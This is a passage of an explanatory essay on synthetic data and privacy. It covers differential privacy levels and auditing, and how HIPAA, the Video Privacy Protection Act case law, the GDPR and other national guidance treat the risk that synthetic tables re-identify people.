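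The guide sorts privacy levels into three tiers: strong for ε up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak or nonexistent above that. Many research papers and products use values in the middle tier. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues call ε = 10 "formally almost vacuous", which is consistent with the 99.995 percent in the table above. They argue that such values are acceptable because real attackers are weaker than the definition assumes and smaller values often make the data useless. They recommend removing obvious personal details first and then testing the result with attacks. Programs like AIM can sometimes reach the strong tier for tables, but large models trained on text or images cannot yet in practice.

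An ε also means little until the holder specifies what counts as one unit of data. If Ruiz was admitted five times and the unit is a row, ε = 1 protects each admission separately, but the guarantee for all five together weakens to ε = 5. An observer's confidence that she was a patient could then rise from 50 percent to as much as 99.3 percent. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting everything a person contributed, for example by capping the number of rows per person and dividing ε by the cap. Treating a whole hospital as one unit would give stronger protection, but some methods would then need data from tens of thousands of hospitals.

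### What auditing adds

Mistakes like the one in PrivBay and PATEGAN are still easy to make. The usual calculation of ε assumes that the program picks each record for a batch independently at random. Most programs instead shuffle the records and work through them in order, so the true ε can be up to four times the calculated one.

Auditors look for such errors by attacking the finished system. They plant canaries in the training data, keep similar ones out, and see how well an attack tells the two groups apart. Ignoring δ, the result gives a lower limit on the true ε:

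ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

Suppose an attack identifies 20 percent of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. At ε = 1, an attack with that false-positive rate should identify no more than 2.7 percent. The ratio here is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3, so a claim of ε = 1 must be false unless the result was a fluke. Auditors therefore allow for sampling error before they report a lower limit on ε.

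An audit cannot prove that a system is private, because a better attack might succeed where the auditor's failed. But it can reveal that two models with the same ε leak different amounts, which can happen when their developers choose different batch sizes or learning rates. Auditors must also decide whether to attack the model or only the synthetic table. Attacking the model is the stricter test, but it may expose weaknesses that nobody could exploit from the table alone.

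### How far the promise holds

Reitinger now writes that adding differential privacy "seeks to offer" the best of both worlds but necessarily reduces utility. Researchers who work with data, interviewed by Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), saw the potential for wider access but worried that the noise would lead to wrong conclusions. Rosenblatt and colleagues have also proposed testing this directly by repeating a published study's statistical tests on the synthetic data and counting how often the conclusion stays the same.

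The approach is already in use for sensitive records, including a national release of medical data by Hod and Canetti (2024). A hospital with 50,000 patients could plausibly publish a table that shows how heat stroke varies with age and season while giving each patient strong protection. The hospital would do best to choose those statistics in advance, since a program like AIM does not guarantee accuracy for statistics it did not measure. But choosing in advance defeats part of the purpose of sharing rows, which was to let outsiders ask questions the hospital had not thought of.

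## How privacy statutes treat synthetic data

Suppose Ana Ruiz's hospital and her video service each train a plain generator on their records and want to publish the synthetic tables. Each table has a small chance of exposing a real person to a skilled attacker. According to *Privacy and Synthetic Datasets*, statutes that "overweigh" this chance make a holder strip out every identifier, which makes the data useless, while statutes that "downplay" it let a holder freely share information that is only one step removed from a name. The federal rule on health records is a good test of the first criticism, and the Video Privacy Protection Act of the second.

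### The hospital and HIPAA's two routes

The hospital has to follow the Privacy Rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with information that identifies a patient. But a hospital may use such information to create data that identifies nobody, and the rule does not restrict what the hospital does with that data. Commentators in the National Law Review think this may allow hospitals to turn patient records into synthetic ones, subject to certain obligations. Section 164.514 of the rule gives two ways to show that data no longer identifies anyone.

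One way, known as Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 types of identifier belonging to patients or to their relatives, employers or household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers and medical record numbers. The list also covers every date tied to a patient, except the year, and every place smaller than a state, though the hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The list ends with any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

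It is unclear how this list applies to synthetic data. An artificial heat stroke patient may have an exact admission date, but no real person was admitted under that record, so a lawyer could argue that the hospital has removed all the real dates. However, the generator may have copied some of them, and the list doesn't allow even a few to remain. *Of Legal Tangles and Synthetic Datasets Part 2*, a post by the privacy software nonprofit OpenMined, takes the strict view that even a minuscule probability of identification would prohibit the release. A cautious hospital would blank out the dates and neighborhoods in its synthetic table too, and lose the detail that made synthetic data more attractive than anonymization.

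The other way is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. If the risk is low enough, exact dates and full ZIP codes can stay. Speakers at a webinar of the Sentinel Initiative, the Food and Drug Administration's drug safety monitoring system, presented both routes as possible ways for synthetic data to count as de-identified.

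Expert Determination considerably weakens the charge of strictness, because a hospital does not have to show that a leak is impossible. OpenMined's strict view leaves this route out. The remaining objections are cost and uncertainty. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, has declined to set a number for "very small", and experts have no agreed method for measuring the risk from synthetic data. A hospital that chooses this route has to pay for an opinion that the department might later dispute. The list is cheap and predictable, so many hospitals will probably prefer it even when it means losing useful detail.

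HIPAA can also be too lax. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) criticizes it as too simplistic to protect privacy. For instance, HIPAA's list of identifiers does not mention hospital charges, so a $3 million bill could stay in the table unless someone decided that it was a "unique characteristic". A low average risk could also mislead an expert, since Stadler and colleagues found that the danger was concentrated in a few outliers.

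Both routes also concern whether someone can identify a patient from the data. It is unclear whether membership inference counts as identification under the rule, however much it harms the patient. Under the 2025 methodology, the holder would weigh both the severity and the likelihood of each such "feared event", while HIPAA's "very small" standard refers only to likelihood.

### The video service and the ordinary person

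Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after a newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. A customer can sue a video service that knowingly discloses "personally identifiable information", which the Act defines to include information that identifies a person as having requested or obtained specific videos. A court can award at least $2,500 in damages.

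Such definitions often leave out details that identify people only in combination. In slides for a class at Columbia University, Bellovin cites Sweeney's estimate that birth date, gender and ZIP code single out 87 percent of Americans, and another study's estimate of 63 percent. He complains that these fields "are not considered PII". The Video Privacy Protection Act neither lists identifiers nor offers an expert route, so the courts have had to decide how hard it can be to identify someone from the information the Act covers.

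In 2016 two federal appeals courts gave different answers. *Yershov v. Gannett* concerned the *USA Today* app, which sent Adobe the title of each video a user watched, along with the phone's location and its Android ID. According to the complaint, Adobe could use the ID to find the user's profile in its files. The First Circuit let the suit go ahead because the disclosure was reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal which videos Yershov had watched. The court added that in other cases the link to a person might be too uncertain or require too much unforeseeable detective work.

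In *In re Nickelodeon*, children under 13 who had watched videos on Nickelodeon's websites alleged that its owner, Viacom, had disclosed their viewing to Google together with IP addresses and cookie codes. The Third Circuit held that the Video Privacy Protection Act covers only information that would readily permit an ordinary person to identify someone's viewing. The judges wrote that an IP address or cookie code "would likely be of little help" to an average person.

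The Ninth Circuit adopted the ordinary-person test in 2017, and the Second Circuit followed in May 2025 with *Solomon v. Flipps Media*. Flipps, a streaming service, used a Facebook tracking tool on its website. When Solomon watched a video, the tool sent Facebook code containing the video's title and her Facebook ID, a number that leads to a user's profile when added to Facebook's web address. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of her suit because an ordinary person could not find the number in the code and use it to identify her.

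A plain synthetic table would pass this test more easily than the data in any of these cases. It contains no device or account numbers, and an attacker may have to train many models to learn anything from it. Reitinger warns that the Act permits sharing even when a skilled investigator could re-identify people, so a synthetic table could pass despite leaking private information. The same test might have helped Netflix, which settled after subscribers sued it under the Act over its contest data. Matching the ratings to names had taken two computer scientists, and an ordinary person could hardly have done it.

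The *Yershov* test is stricter because it considers what the recipient can do. The video service could still argue that a small chance of a leak does not make identification reasonably likely. It could also argue that it did not "knowingly" disclose anything about a particular subscriber, since it did not know whose record might leak. The service would face a serious risk of liability under either test if its table reproduced a subscriber's name next to a film title and it published the table anyway.

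The ordinary-person test lets a business work out its obligations without investigating every recipient. But it suits synthetic data poorly, because the people able to exploit a leak are specialists. Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger accept the test for video rentals but think that plain synthetic data should probably not be acceptable for health data or data from children. These categories can overlap. The viewers in *Nickelodeon* were children, and the court still applied the ordinary-person test to their data.

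### What differential privacy changes

Adding differential privacy would help the hospital most with Expert Determination, because the expert could document a calculated limit on privacy loss. At ε = 10, however, that limit is so loose that the expert would need other evidence, such as simulated attacks, to call the risk "very small".

*Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023) derives a limit that is closer to HIPAA's wording. It applies to local differential privacy, a stricter version in which each person's information is randomized separately. Suppose an attacker sees one randomized output and has to guess which of n equally likely people it came from. The best guess is always the person most likely to have produced that output. Writing o for an output and i for a person, and leaving out δ, the attacker's chance of success is

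(1/n) × Σₒ maxᵢ Pr[o | i] ≤ (1/n) × Σₒ e^ε × Pr[o | person 1] = e^ε / n

The inequality holds because no one can be more than e^ε times as likely as person 1 to produce a given output, and person 1's probabilities add up to 1 across all outputs. With 50,000 people, the attacker's chance is at most about 1 in 18,400 at ε = 1 and 44 percent at ε = 10. A hospital that trains a generator with DP-SGD cannot use this formula directly, because DP-SGD adds noise during training, not to each patient's record.

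The same paper shows that k-anonymity can also ensure a low risk under this measure, and that the risk can be low without either k-anonymity or differential privacy. A statute that required differential privacy by name would therefore exclude some safe releases, which is one of the faults Bellovin and colleagues want to correct.

Differential privacy does less to settle the Safe Harbor question. The hospital could argue that any date in its table would have been almost as likely to appear if Ruiz had never been admitted, but the Safe Harbor list does not refer to probability. The video service has little legal reason to use differential privacy where courts apply the ordinary-person test, because its plain table would probably pass already and the added noise would make the data less useful. Under *Yershov*, a small ε could help the service show that identification was not foreseeable.

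Reitinger and the computer scientist Amol Deshpande proposed a more precise rule in *Epsilon-Differential Privacy, and a Two-Step Test for Quantifying Reidentification Risk* (2023), published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*:

1. Use ε to calculate the "guess difference", which serves as a proxy for the risk of re-identification.
2. Determine the highest risk of re-identification that the relevant statute tolerates.

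If the guess difference is no higher than the tolerated risk, the holder may share anything the differentially private procedure produces.

To see how such a rule could work, suppose the risk is the most that a release could improve an even guess about whether Ruiz was a patient:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε) − 1/2

This comes to 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 23 points at ε = 1. If the law allowed an improvement of 5 points, the hospital would have to keep ε at or below ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

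With the test, a hospital would know before releasing data whether the release was legal, and legislators could set a lower limit for health records than for film ratings. The limit is hard to find in existing law, because "very small" has no official number and whether an ordinary person could identify someone depends on skill, which does not translate naturally into a probability. A court would have to choose the number. It would also need to check that the program achieved its stated ε, since PrivBay and PATEGAN did not achieve theirs.

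### European law and official guidance

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information. To decide whether information is anonymous, a holder considers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, time and available technology. This test is closer to HIPAA's expert route than to the ordinary-person test, because the holder must consider specialists if they are reasonably likely to try to identify someone. In 2014, European regulators recommended checking whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person.

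These checks were designed for datasets and are awkward to apply to artificial rows, because a synthetic patient may be unique in the table without corresponding to a real person. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* therefore applies the GDPR's definition to the generative model and uses privacy attacks to test for each kind of identification. It concludes that synthetic data techniques alone do not ensure sufficient anonymization. According to the paper, differential privacy can provide strong protection, but checking how closely artificial rows resemble real ones cannot.

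The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a similar approach to AI models in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. Ganev (2023) argues in *When Synthetic Data Met Regulation* that synthetic data from models with differential privacy can meet the legal standard for anonymity. But the law does not specify a value for ε, so a European hospital faces much the same uncertainty as one that relies on a HIPAA expert.

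Guidance from other countries is more practical:

- **United Kingdom:** The Information Commissioner's Office recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. This intruder is competent and determined and can use the internet, libraries and public records, but normally has no specialist skills such as hacking. The office warns that synthetic data becomes more revealing as it gets closer to the original, and suggests differential privacy as one possible safeguard.
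- **Singapore:** The Personal Data Protection Commission's 2024 guide tells holders to understand their data, prepare it, generate the synthetic version, assess the risk of re-identification and manage whatever risk remains. GovTech adds advice on interpreting simulated attacks. A successful attack matters more if the holder plans to publish the data than if it will stay within the organization, and some attacks assume unrealistic access or computing power. A small dataset with many unique records will often do badly however good the generator is.
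- **South Korea:** The Personal Information Protection Commission's 2024 guide tells holders to test both the safety and the usefulness of synthetic data, and to have a review committee assess the results before anyone uses the data.

The intruder in the British test is more capable than the ordinary person in American video privacy cases but less capable than the attacker in the linkage game. A hospital that tested its synthetic data only against such an intruder could miss the leaks that Stadler and colleagues found.

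### Later legal scholarship

Lee cites the article mainly for its account of the technology, including failed anonymization, the tradeoffs of k-anonymity and differential privacy, the design of GANs, and the possibility that synthetic data will leak. He refers readers to other scholars on whether privacy law covers synthetic data at all. Lee is more optimistic than Bellovin and colleagues. He writes that synthetic data could "in theory" leak but should generally improve privacy, and that banks could pool synthetic transactions to train better fraud detectors. Stadler and colleagues had measured such leaks three years earlier, so "in theory" was too mild by 2025. Lee does want the law to encourage developers to disclose how they generate synthetic data, which would help outsiders find mistakes like the one in PrivBay.

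In *Synthetic Data: Legal Implications of the Data-Generation Revolution* (2024), Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argue that synthetic data upsets the balance existing laws strike between privacy, usefulness and other values. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes set out and respond to their argument in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2025). Converting real records into synthetic ones reduces the risk of re-identification, but it may also take the data outside privacy law and leave people without legal protection if something goes wrong. Bellovin and colleagues similarly complain that some statutes are too lax. Gal and Lynskey think synthetic data strengthens the case for regulating how organizations use data. They also warn that extending privacy law to cover harmful inferences could make much useful data harder to use.

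Cofone and colleagues do not cite the article, but they take a similar argument further. They consider the legal division between identifiable and anonymous data unworkable, in large part because it ignores what data reveals about groups. Suppose the video service's table shows which films gay subscribers tend to watch. An advertiser could use that pattern to guess the sexual orientation of someone who never subscribed. Inaccurate patterns can also do harm, since a company may act on a false guess about someone.

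This seriously limits the remedy that Bellovin and colleagues propose. Differential privacy does not hide general patterns, so even a flawless implementation would allow the advertiser's guess. However, any accurate statistics about groups allow similar guesses, and preventing such guesses altogether would mean giving up most of the research that data sharing is supposed to support. Cofone and colleagues suggest assessing the privacy risks of synthetic data as carefully as those of collected data, and regulating or banning particular harmful uses directly.

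Their account of re-identification is less convincing. They separate "transformed" data, which alters real records to hide details, from "augmented" data, which extends a real dataset and includes the output of GANs. They write that augmented data mostly avoids re-identification because its rows represent hypothetical people, though they acknowledge that it can leak information in principle. But in experiments by Stadler and colleagues, whom they cite, a synthetic table generated by a GAN exposed one patient almost as completely as the real records did. A regulator who relied on these categories could give the least scrutiny to the kind of generator that Bellovin and colleagues warned about.
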